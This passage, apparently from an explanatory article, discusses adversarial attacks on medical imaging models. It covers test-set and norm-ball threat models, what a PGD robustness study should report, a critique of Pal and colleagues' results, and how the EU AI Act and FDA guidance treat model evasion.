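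Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit model to zero by altering only the background, with no limit on the pixel changes. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six attempts.

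Medical fraud seems to fit their argument. The dishonest dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario needs an image that looks genuine, but the insurer has no original to compare it with. The dermatologist could change the lighting or the angle, or photograph a harmless mole repeatedly and submit whichever picture the model classifies as melanoma.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed in the same paper. He argued that counting a model's errors on ordinary inputs is not enough to judge its security, because some errors are much easier to find, repeat and transfer to other models. He proposed weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely. In one example, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

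*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow also co-wrote, accepts that the norm ball is a very limited model of real threats, but defends it as precise enough for other researchers to test and refute claims. A model may withstand small perturbations and still fail against a realistic attacker, but if it fails inside the ball, it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

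That makes the ball a reasonable minimum test, although an attacker with more freedom in changing the image may have less access to the model. Some of the perturbations that fooled tumour-slide models were smaller than half a grey level and would disappear when the image was saved in 8 bits. Failure at such a small ε shows that the model is sensitive, but not that anyone could exploit the weakness in a hospital.

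### What a study should report

The table lists the minimum information a reader needs to interpret a PGD test of a clinical model, and applies that list to the PGD test Pal and colleagues used for comparison.

| Item | Reason | Pal and colleagues' PGD test |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and pixel scale | The same ε allows different changes on different scales | Neither |
| ε, with a clinical justification | A ball that is too large contains images with a different correct diagnosis | No ε |
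| Step size and number of steps | A short search may never reach the limit | Neither |
| Random restarts | One run can miss what another finds | None reported |
| A second kind of attack | Every attack misses some images | FGSM and Carlini–Wagner |
| Shuffled-noise control | It separates the effect of the pattern from that of noise | None |
| Reader test | SSIM cannot show that the diagnosis is unchanged | Only for the diffusion images |
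| Results for each finding | An average can hide the worst case | Atelectasis separately, the other diseases pooled |

A clinically justified ε depends on the faintest finding the model has to detect. The average stroke penumbra has a contrast of 2.6 HU, so ε would have to stay below half of that, 1.3 HU. That is about 4 grey levels in an 80 HU brain window but less than 1 in a 400 HU window. Because the limit differs between findings, a study should plot accuracy against ε and let readers pick the value that fits their use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, which also checks that the attack's search works.

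When a paper omits its attack settings, it is hard to tell whether a model survived because it is robust or because the attack was weak. The table gives Pal and colleagues' AUCs for atelectasis on three common network types.

| Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
| FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
| PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.534 |
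| Diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |

PGD barely affected the ResNet, although other researchers have reduced the AUC of undefended ResNets to zero by changing pixels by a few grey levels. FGSM did more damage than PGD on two of the three networks, which is a standard warning sign that PGD searched poorly for perturbations. The perturbations may have been generated on the DenseNet and transferred badly to the other networks, but the paper does not say so. The diffusion attack lowers the AUC, but the results do not support the claim that it is stronger than PGD, because a properly run PGD attack would probably have lowered the AUC much more than this one did.

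The diffusion attack also lacks a control. Redrawing an X-ray changes it even without an adversarial aim, but Pal and colleagues do not report the AUC for images redrawn with an ordinary prompt. That comparison would serve the same purpose as shuffled noise in a PGD test.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions these attacks by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". As adopted, the high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

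The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists model evasion among the security threats that manufacturers should consider in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. In model evasion, somebody alters an input to make a model misclassify it. In its guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the agency asks manufacturers for a threat model and security testing, including attempts to break into the device. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding.

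Neither the AI Act nor the FDA guidance sets an epsilon, a norm or a minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer has to choose all three and justify them for its device.
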